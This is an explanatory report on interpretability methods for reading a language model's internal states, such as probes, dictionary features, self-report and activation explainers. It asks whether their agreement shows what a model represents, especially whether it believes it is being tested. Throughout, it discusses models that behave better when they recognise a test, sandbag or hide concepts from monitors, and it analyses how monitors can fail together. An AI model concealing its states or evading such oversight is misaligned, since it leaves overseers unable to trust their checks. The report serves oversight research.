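# Could a language model show the same false concept to probes, dictionary features and self-report?

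## What probes, dictionary features and self-reports each read

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, which carry information that may never appear in the output, such as a guess about who the user is. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They train small classifiers (probes) on the numbers, break them down into a learned dictionary of features, ask the model directly (self-report), or train a second model to describe the numbers in words. This report uses "reader" to mean any method that turns a model's internal state into a claim about what the model represents. Researchers tend to treat agreement between readers as evidence for a claim, but the strength of that evidence depends on what information each reader uses and how it learned to produce its answer.

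Probes, dictionary features and self-reports can all be used to examine whether a model believes it is being tested. Developers decide whether to release a model partly from its behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it will with real users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. Most developers measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, which misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write about it.

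A working definition of "believe" comes from *Telling FIBS*, a work on lie detection by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). A model believes a statement if the text in front of it clearly supports the statement, if it asserts the statement once an incentive to say the opposite is gone, or if it did well on training data that it could not have predicted without absorbing the statement. When a prompt announces a test, the model meets the first condition for believing it is being tested. Most tests are unannounced, so evidence of that belief has to come from somewhere other than the prompt.

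### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, then passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer the model holds one vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) labels each activation by its token position and layer. A 200-token prompt in an 80-layer model therefore yields 16,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long.

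An activation can depend on every token before it but on none after it. Researchers often read the activation at the last token of a prompt because it can draw on the whole prompt. Results also depend on the layer. Heidari and colleagues' classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones at some layers of a model but did worse than chance at other layers of the same model.

### Linear probes

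A probe is a small classifier that detects one named concept in activations. The linear kind computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a learned vector of the same length and b is a learned constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results, so it measures how far the activation points in the direction w. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which uses probes to screen conversations for harmful content, passes the score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and treats the result as a probability. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no.

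The direction w comes from labelled examples. Logistic regression adjusts w and b to match the scores to the labels as closely as possible. A simpler method takes a difference of averages. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair containing a statement that the model is talking to a real user and the other a statement that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted one last-token activation from the other in each pair, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built their direction in a similar way. For each new prompt, they computed the dot product at every token, averaged over the tokens and compared the average with a threshold.

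*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that only 100 examples per class are enough to fit a direction for harmful intent. It also reports that two ways of extracting activations at the same layer gave nearly perpendicular directions, and that removing one left the other almost intact. A successful probe has therefore found a direction that separates the examples, but not necessarily the one the model uses.

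Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Heidari and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six open models they examined. Nguyen and colleagues reached 0.816 on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

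AUROC covers every possible threshold, though, and anyone who runs a monitor has to pick one. They usually fix the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the probe wrongly flags, and then report recall, the share of real cases that it catches. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a lie detector on two models that denied having the same hidden goal, when only one of them was lying. With a threshold set beforehand on other data, the detector caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The detector was a larger "axial" probe, which combines many layers and tokens, rather than a linear one. Those are good results, but if one denial in a thousand were a lie, a 3% false-positive rate would mean about 30 false alarms for each lie caught.

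Hollinsworth and colleagues could assemble 163,016 labelled transcripts because the text shows whether a statement contradicts something established earlier. Labelling whether a model took a prompt for a test is harder, because the text doesn't settle it. Researchers instead label prompts by their wording or by whether they came from a benchmark or a chat log. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that both origins can mislead, because real users also test models and a model may treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request.

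Heidari and colleagues also compared their probe's scores with what the models wrote, prompt by prompt. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and at every layer, and was mostly no better than a random direction would give. They then steered four of the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations during generation, and talk of being in a test rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So a direction can influence what a model writes even when it poorly predicts what the model will write about a given prompt.

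### Dictionary features

A probe covers one concept that a person chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts with no concept at all. It is a shallow second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out the standard design. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of strengths f, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation ĥ:

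f = σ(Eh + e)

ĥ = Df + d

E and D are learned matrices, e and d are learned vectors, and σ is a function that sets weak entries to zero. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, called a dictionary feature. The list f is much longer than h, but nearly all of its entries are zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term, the reconstruction term, is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second, the sparsity term, counts the non-zero entries in f, and λ sets how heavily each one is penalized. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that the wrong number of active features leads to incorrect features. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. These SAEs have over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap.

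Training gives each feature a column number but no name. To label a feature, someone collects the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model writes down what they seem to share. The label describes the texts that activate the feature, which can differ greatly from what the feature does inside the model, as an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows. They instructed a model to underperform on a quiz about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then steered it with features chosen by label to see whether the accuracy came back. The best feature recovered about 25% of the loss. A feature labelled as Japanese emoticons and cutesy text recovered almost 22%, while one labelled as accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect.

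To answer the test question, an analyst looks for features labeled as relating to tests or evaluations and checks whether they are active on the prompt. If the dictionary has no such feature, this method can't answer the question. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the features together fail to reproduce. If the model represents something only in that part, a person reading the feature list won't see it.

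### Self-report

Self-report is the most direct method and needs no access to activations. Someone asks the model whether it thinks the conversation is a test, and the model answers. Self-report can also give a numerical score. In their lie-detection work, Hollinsworth and colleagues subtract the log-probability of the denying reply from that of the admitting reply. One can then apply a threshold to this score, as with a probe's.

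Asking a model whether it was being tested gives very different results from counting how often it mentions tests unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, on two successive models from the developer Anthropic. When the institute asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified test settings 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, which on its own would suggest that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

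The 45.5% figure may not reflect what the model recognised while it was working. Nguyen and colleagues note that asking about tests is itself a sign of a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) add that a follow-up question lets the model review the whole transcript and combine clues it had not combined when it acted. They also note that the answer is reliable only if the model is honest.

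### Activation explainers

An activation explainer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The two main designs differ in whether anyone supplies the right answers during training.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, supply them. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by an ordinary question, and at an early layer the researchers add the activation under study, v, to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

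h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the activation it is added to. The oracle then answers the question in plain language. It learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some ask about instructions in the target model's system prompt, such as the tone it should take. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. A third group asks the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activation. Nobody has known answers about whether a model thinks it is in a test, so the oracle has to generalise from its training on that question. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it also tends to answer even when its confidence is low.

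The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does without known answers. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text z. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the activation from it. Training minimises the average squared error of this round trip:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

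where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that a text from which one can rebuild an activation must contain a good deal of what was in it. Copies of the model without preparation write nonsense at first, so the developers begin with ordinary supervised training on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of the source texts. After that the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns by regression on those same texts.

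The quality score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. The preparatory stage reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8, so reconstructions from their text still miss 20% to 40% of the variance. A high score doesn't mean that any particular sentence is true, because the loss rewards reconstruction and has no term for truth, and some explanations make plainly false claims about the source text.

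Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to 50 tokens sampled from each transcript of Claude Opus 4.6, and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 explanations indicated a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, in which the model never mentioned a test, and 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was under 1% for real conversations from users who had opted in. This difference between tests and real use is better evidence than the absolute rates, which mean little because the one-in-50 threshold is arbitrary. The readings also moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and generally fell or stayed level when they made the test prompts more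 realistic. But the researchers had no independent record of what the model believed.

### Checking readers against a known answer

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that supplies such a record, or something close to it. It is a planted model, meaning one that researchers give a known hidden property so they can score readers against the truth. The team trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. They then built several readers on the original model, so that no reader could learn what the sign meant, and applied them to activations from before the sign appeared. The readers had to separate runs with the sign from runs without it within each set of prompts, so telling benchmarks from chat logs did not help.

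None of the methods was reliable. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts, and the best activation oracle had 0.632. The highest figure, 0.717, came from the Jacobian Lens, which converts an activation into scores for words by approximating the model's later layers with an average linear map. These figures overstate the methods' performance, since each is the best of ten or more variants. Directions from contrast pairs, the method Heidari and colleagues used, scored between 0.45 and 0.56, which is roughly chance.

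The section sign is also an imperfect record, because it followed the cues that make a prompt look like a test question but not the cues about a tester's intentions that the original model sometimes remarked on. It didn't depend on format alone, since it almost disappeared when the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, even on standard benchmark questions. The experiment did not include dictionary features or NLAs, so how they would have done on this model is unknown.

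### False concepts

A reader can score well while detecting the wrong thing. A false concept is an internal pattern that readers identify as one concept while the model's behaviour depends on another. For evaluation awareness, the most likely candidate is format. Benchmark items tend to be multiple-choice questions or neat word problems, and chat messages seldom are, so a probe that learned to detect the layout would look like a probe for evaluation awareness.

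Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated evaluation from benchmark format. She trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, using benchmark questions and real chat messages of matched length. The probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the chat messages. When another model rewrote chat messages into benchmark format without mentioning a test, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation. A formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect. The probe flagged none of the conversational prompts that stood in for an informal evaluation.

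When Devbunova trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label, it wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the reformatted chat messages and caught all the informal evaluation prompts. This is an improvement, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. The informal prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which a model has little reason to see as a test. The probe's training data included other lines from that dataset, so it may have learned to recognise the dataset. Devbunova also didn't measure behaviour. Her result establishes that a pattern can look like evaluation awareness when it actually reflects layout, but calling it a false concept in the full sense would also require showing that the model acts on something else.

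Her first probe failed in two ways. On the informal evaluation prompts, it missed the concept that her labels marked as present. On the reformatted chat messages, it gave false positives. An analyst can check a false positive, but a miss looks exactly like the absence of the concept.

The other readers can also omit something or report something untrue, but not equally often. A dictionary with no feature for tests will miss them, and a feature with a misleading label produces an untrue report. In self-report, a model can fail to mention the test or falsely deny having noticed it. Activation oracles seldom fail by omission, because they answer whatever they are asked. NLAs can leave things out, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with theirs. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA indicated awareness of the test less often than the model stated it outright,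 and even the explanations for tokens right next to such a statement did not mention it.

When every method fails to detect a concept that is present, the result is a joint miss. When every method reports the same false concept, an analyst sees several differently built methods supporting one conclusion. Researchers ordinarily count agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing as support for the measurement, and call it convergent validity. If a probe, a dictionary feature, an activation explainer and the model's own answer all indicate that the model does not think it is being tested, does their agreement show that they are right?

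## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Agreement between methods supports a claim only if the methods would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. Four methods that all miss the same things provide little more evidence than one. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because nobody can observe a trait like honesty directly and every test of it is imperfect.

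### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test score as partly a product of the trait and partly a product of the method, such as the form of a questionnaire or a rater's general impression of the person. They cite 1920 ratings of teachers in which intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, where 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The raters' overall opinion of each teacher explains that figure better than any real link between intelligence and voice.

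Two methods that share an influence other than the trait will agree even if neither measures the trait. Campbell and Fiske therefore require discriminant validity as well as convergent validity, meaning that measurements of different traits should not correlate strongly. Checking both takes at least two traits and two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix lists the correlation between every pair of measurements.

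The methods also need to differ. Agreement between two nearly identical methods only establishes reliability, which Campbell and Fiske place on a continuum with validity. Agreement between two probes trained on the same examples from different random starting points is near the reliability end, while agreement between a probe and a self-report is closer to the validity end.

The matrix below uses invented correlations to compare three methods on two concepts, "this is a test" and "this text is laid out like an exam", which Devbunova's first probe confused. Each method scores each prompt for both concepts.

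| | Probe: test | Probe: layout | Feature: test | Feature: layout | Self-report: test | Self-report: layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: test | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Probe: layout | 0.28 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Feature: test | 0.60 | 0.12 | (0.85) | | | |
| Feature: layout | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.31 | (0.85) | | |
| Self-report: test | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 | (0.80) | |
| Self-report: layout | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

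The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, here the correlation between a reader's scores on the original prompts and on reworded copies. Campbell and Fiske look first at the entries for one concept and two different readers, which they call validity values. These should be well above zero, and here they run from 0.53 to 0.60. They should also exceed the entries in which both the concept and the reader differ, which here are 0.11 or 0.12. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests frequently failed this second requirement.

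A harder requirement is that a reader's score for "test" correlates better with another reader's score for "test" than with its own score for "layout". Self-report comes closest to failing, with a correlation of 0.53 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The last requirement is that the concepts relate to each other in the same pattern whichever reader measures them. Checking this takes at least three concepts.

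If all three readers' "test" scores actually tracked layout, the validity values could stay the same, and a researcher who looked only at those would not notice the problem. But the entries of 0.11 and 0.12 would rise to nearly 0.6, because every reader would be measuring layout for both concepts. To detect this, the researcher needs prompts in which tests and exam layout don't always occur together, such as Devbunova's reformatted chat messages. If every test in the set is multiple choice, even perfect readers will give correlated scores for the two concepts.

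Method effects of this size are common in real data. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed figures that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. When two methods overlap, all the correlations between them go up, including the validity values. Campbell and Fiske therefore compared the validity values with the entries around them, and suspected that this "relative validity" was the most anyone could hope for in practice.

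Researchers have begun to use the matrix on language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates models' scores on a new personality questionnaire with their scores on an established one. Because both are questionnaires, their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. The study's human ratings of 2,500 model responses are a more independent check. The researchers preferred these to ratings by language models, which might share biases with the models they judge.

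The project page *F03 — Convergent Validity* applies the idea to methods for finding circuits, the groups of model components that carry out a task. It treats a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong convergence, but notes that a shared bias could also produce a correlation that high.

The matrix can only rule out the rival concepts that someone included, so a false concept that resembles none of them would pass. It also works by correlating scores, so it provides no evidence if a model hides a concept so well that every reader's score stays flat.

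### What three clean readings are worth

An auditor who finds nothing still needs to know how likely it is that the model hides a harmful concept. Suppose the auditor initially puts that probability at 10%, and each of three readers misses such a concept 10% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. Suppose also that all three readers find nothing.

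If the readers err independently, their individual probabilities multiply:

P(three clean | present) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

P(three clean | absent) = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

Bayes' rule weights each figure by its starting probability and takes the first as a share of the total:

P(present | three clean) = (0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.857) = 0.00013

The risk has fallen from 10% to about 0.013%, or roughly 1 in 7,700. Now add a 5% chance that, when the concept is present, a single cause blinds all three readers. The rest of the time they err independently, as before:

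P(three clean | present) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

P(present | three clean) = (0.1 × 0.05095) / (0.1 × 0.05095 + 0.9 × 0.857) = 0.0066

The risk is now about 0.66%, fifty times higher. The next table extends both calculations to other numbers of readers.

| Clean readings, no alarms | Risk if errors are independent | Risk with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
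| 2 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 0.66% |
| 4 | 0.0014% | 0.68% |
| 10 | 0.000000002% | 0.92% |

Adding readers stops helping because nearly all of the 0.05095 comes from the common cause. A fourth reader reduces the independent part from 0.00095 to 0.000095 but does not change the 0.05. The risk rises slightly, because the fourth reader has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a harmless model but no chance of raising an alarm on a model that blinds its readers. If the readers never gave false alarms, the risk would level off at 0.55% instead, since 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.9) = 0.0055.

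Better readers don't help much either. If each reader missed only 1% of hidden concepts instead of 10%, three clean readings would still leave a risk of 0.64%. Halving the chance of a common cause instead would nearly halve the risk, to 0.34%. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a common cause would double the original 0.013% risk.

Adding the common cause raises each reader's overall miss rate from 10% to 14.5%, but this increase does not explain the higher risk. If the independent errors shrink so that the overall rate stays at 10%, the remaining risk is still 0.65%. Two sets of readers with identical individual scores can therefore leave risks that differ by a factor of fifty, depending on how often all the readers in a set miss together. Estimating that rate takes separate tests.

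The same arithmetic applies to false concepts. If all three readers raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the chance that the harmful concept is present rises from 10% to 99.8%. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of containing some pattern that triggers all three, that chance rises only to 62%. A fourth alarm lowers it to 59%.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare independent and perfectly correlated failures to argue for research on safety techniques that fail in different conditions. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all fail together is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent and 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated. If a common cause made all ten fail 5% of the time, the chance would be about 1 in 20, much closer to the perfectly correlated case. Dung and Mai analyze seven techniques, including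 interpretability, and tentatively conclude that many of their failure modes are shared.

### Unanimous evidence

The small rise at the fourth reading is a mild case of an effect that *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies in detail. The paper's first example is a Roman pot found in Britain, equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

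The first few positive results raise the probability of a British origin, to about 95% after five. Further positives lower it, because tests on an ordinary British pot should have produced a negative by then. The probability falls to about 62% after twenty positives in a row and eventually returns to 50%.

Gunn and colleagues' second example is a police line-up, with error rates taken from experiments on eyewitnesses. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. They connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant if its judges voted unanimously to condemn. A dissenting vote was a sign that the proceedings as a whole had not been biased.

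A single alarm can also be reassuring when the other readers come back clean. With five readers and the 5% chance of a common cause, five clean readings leave a 0.71% risk of a hidden concept. Four clean readings and one alarm leave only 0.023%, because a cause that makes every reader miss the concept can't produce an alarm. This holds only if the cause affects all the readers or none. If there is also a 1% chance that a hidden concept escapes exactly the four readers that came back clean, the risk rises to 2.4%. That is higher than with five clean readings, so dismissing the alarm as noise would be a serious mistake.

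The pot example also differs from a deceptive model because contamination is equally likely in British and Italian pots. A long run of positives therefore only returns the probability that a pot is British to its starting value. Gunn and colleagues note that if 80% of contaminated pots were British, the probability would settle at 80%. In the worked example, readers are blinded only in models with a harmful concept, so the equivalent share is 100%. After 59 clean readings, the probability of a harmful concept would exceed the original 10%, and it would keep rising towards certainty. No auditor has 59 readers whose false alarms are independent, but in principle, perfect agreement among that many would be evidence of concealment in such a model.

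Gunn and colleagues' third example does include an adversary. Cryptographic software often has to check that a number is prime, and a standard test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test k times should reduce that to 4⁻ᵏ. However, a memory error could make the program accept everything. If p is the probability of such an error, the chance of accepting a non-prime is

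4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p

This is the joint-miss formula from the worked example with one quarter in place of one tenth, and its value cannot fall below p. After a month in memory, p is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, more than 2⁸⁰ times the error rate designers aim for.

When an adversary supplies the number, Gunn and colleagues assume it isn't prime and calculate the chance that the check accepts it, instead of estimating how likely it is to be prime. An auditor can likewise assume the harmful concept is there and ask how often every reader would miss it. The auditor then doesn't have to guess the 10% prior, but still needs to know p. Gunn and colleagues could derive p from Google's records of memory faults, which occur at random. Nobody has comparable records of how often models cause their readers to miss a concept, and a rate from past models might not apply to a more capable one.

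### Programs that fail together

A common-cause, or common-mode, failure occurs when one fault disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. Engineers had hoped to avoid such failures in software by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This works very well if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

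Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and had instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. Six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests.

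If the versions failed independently at those rates, two or more would fail together on about 126 tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such tests, including two on which eight versions failed. Their preliminary analysis found that every common fault involved versions from both universities, so sharing a university didn't explain the overlap. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

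About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found affected two or more programs. One explanation they offer is that ordinary testing catches errors peculiar to one program but leaves those that come from shared misconceptions. If the same is true of probes, dictionary features and self-report, validating each method separately would improve it but make the methods' remaining errors more alike.

Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs that AI agents had written from the original specification in three programming languages. They found 429 coincident failures where independence predicts 115, which supports the main finding. The excess was smaller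 than in 1986, but it persisted across agents and languages.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the concern to software that AI systems write, defend and test. If all three systems share a training distribution, the tester is unlikely to look for the flaws that the builder tends to introduce.

Redundancy still helps when failures are correlated. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. Knight and Leveson likewise said their result meant only that the method may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it never works. In the worked example, three clean readings with a common cause still reduce the risk from 10% to 0.66%, though independent readings would reduce it to 0.013%.

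Both experiments drew their test inputs at random, and neither included anyone trying to make the programs fail. The 1986 programs failed together in about one in 800 tests. Someone who knew which inputs caused these failures could use one every time, so the programs could fail together more often against an adversary than they do on random inputs.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need, even without an adversary. Anyone who claims a risk as low as 0.0014% because four readers agreed has the same problem.

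### One instrument or several

Philosophers of science have a name for the idea that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than repetitive evidence of the same quality: the variety-of-evidence thesis. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, show that the thesis has exceptions. In their model an instrument is fully reliable with probability r. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth. They compare two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. Two instruments are better only if

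2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1

Suppose r = 0.3, a = 0.2, the hypothesis starts at a probability of 50%, and the instruments test it directly. Two positives from one instrument raise that probability to 92.1%, while two from separate instruments raise it to 90.8%. One instrument does slightly better because an instrument that answers at random would rarely give two positives in a row, so getting two is evidence that the instrument works.

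That reasoning holds only if a broken instrument behaves erratically. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, instead models unreliable sources as systematically biased, so a source that errs once will err the same way again. With the same numbers, a second positive from one instrument adds nothing, and the probability of the hypothesis stays at 76%. Positives from two separate instruments still raise it to 90.8%.

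Claveau's version fits a faulty reader better. A probe that has learned to detect exam layout will give the same wrong answer on every exam-like prompt, so its consistency isn't evidence that it detects tests. As intuition suggests, a second reader with different weaknesses is therefore more useful than another run of the first.

Even then the thesis has exceptions. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, describe a source that is 75% likely to be reliable and reports on two different consequences of a hypothesis. Both consequences are unlikely even if the hypothesis is true. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%, but the second lowers it to 67%, because a biased source now explains the two reports better than two unlikely events do. Claveau and Grenier also find exceptions when sources share only some of their weaknesses, which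 is the realistic case for readers. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) relaxes another assumption, that an unreliable instrument's reports carry no information.

Bovens and Hartmann explicitly assume that, before any reports come in, whether an instrument works is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. Claveau and Grenier keep this assumption, and it is the one that matters most for a model that conceals. It holds for a thermometer, which doesn't break because the patient has a fever. But a model with a harmful concept might make its readers fail because it has that concept. A reader's good record on models with nothing to hide would then not show how well it performs on a model that conceals, and evidence of tampering with a reader would raise the probability of a harmful concept.

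An auditor who wants to rely on agreement has to argue directly that a common cause of failure is unlikely. In the worked example, three clean readings bring the risk below 0.1% only if the chance that such a cause makes all three readers miss a hidden concept is under about 0.67%. A fourth clean reading raises that limit to about 0.72%.

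## How honest readers come to make the same mistake

Several readers can fail together even if the model hides nothing. They often use the same activations, are trained on the same texts and get their labels from the same language models, so a flaw in any of these can cause errors in several readers at once.

| Reader | What it works from | What it learns from | Weights in common with the model under study |
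|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, usually at one layer | Labelled texts | None |
| Dictionary features | Activations at one layer | A large body of text, with labels added later | None |
| Activation oracle | Activations, usually at one layer | Questions with known answers | All except a small set of added weights |
| NLA | Activations at one layer | Another model's summaries, then reconstruction | Starts as a copy |
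| Self-report | The whole model and its text | The model's ordinary training | All |
| Trained self-report | The whole model and its text | Models with known planted behaviours | All except a small set of added weights |

### The same activations and layer

A concept can be easier to read at some layers than at others. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle named the word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the layers and 41% of the time from those three quarters of the way through. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle did best at one quarter, the shallowest of the three depths they tried. An auditor who takes every reading from the middle layer risks a joint miss, although a probe might still find the word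 where an oracle doesn't. Reading several layers reduces the risk, but choosing the best one requires examples with known answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown concept doesn't have.

Even at a good layer, a probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this with a published probe for truth. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways:

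alignment with the probe = |w · Dᵢ|

sensitivity of the answer = average of |∂M/∂fᵢ|

Here w is the probe's direction, Dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength. M is the model's raw score for "True" minus its raw score for "False". A feature ranks high on alignment if it can contribute a lot to the probe's score, and high on sensitivity if a small change in its strength would shift the model's answer.

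The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Chance would give fewer than one, but most of the probe's top features were still missing from the other list. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that ranked high in both lists, 13% of the answers changed. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features, however, had the largest effect on the probe's score.

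The study's design partly explains the difference in behaviour, because the researchers chose the features on both lists for their likely effect on the answer. The difference was also smaller on held-out statements, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The small overlap between the lists is more informative. It means that an analyst who explains a probe by looking up the dictionary features closest to its direction will find that the two agree, whether or not the model uses any of those features.

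The probe's direction as a whole does affect the model's answers, and when the researchers combined its weights with how active each feature was, they found 16 features whose removal changed 17.6% of those answers. A probe's largest weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. Combining the weights with activity gives a better guess, which an intervention can then check.

### The same contrast texts

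Two methods that learn from the same examples can also learn the same accidental pattern, as Devbunova's probe did with exam layout. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how strong such a pattern must be to cause problems. They generated 382,459 sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then made pairs of labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often, and trained probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from two small models.

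Each method's score was the correlation between a concept and the one probe or feature that tracked it best, averaged over the concepts. The probes' scores held steady until the correlation between the paired labels reached about 0.5, and then fell. They still scored higher than the SAEs up to a correlation of 0.9. The scores of one kind of SAE, which learns from the differences between paired activations, held steady throughout.

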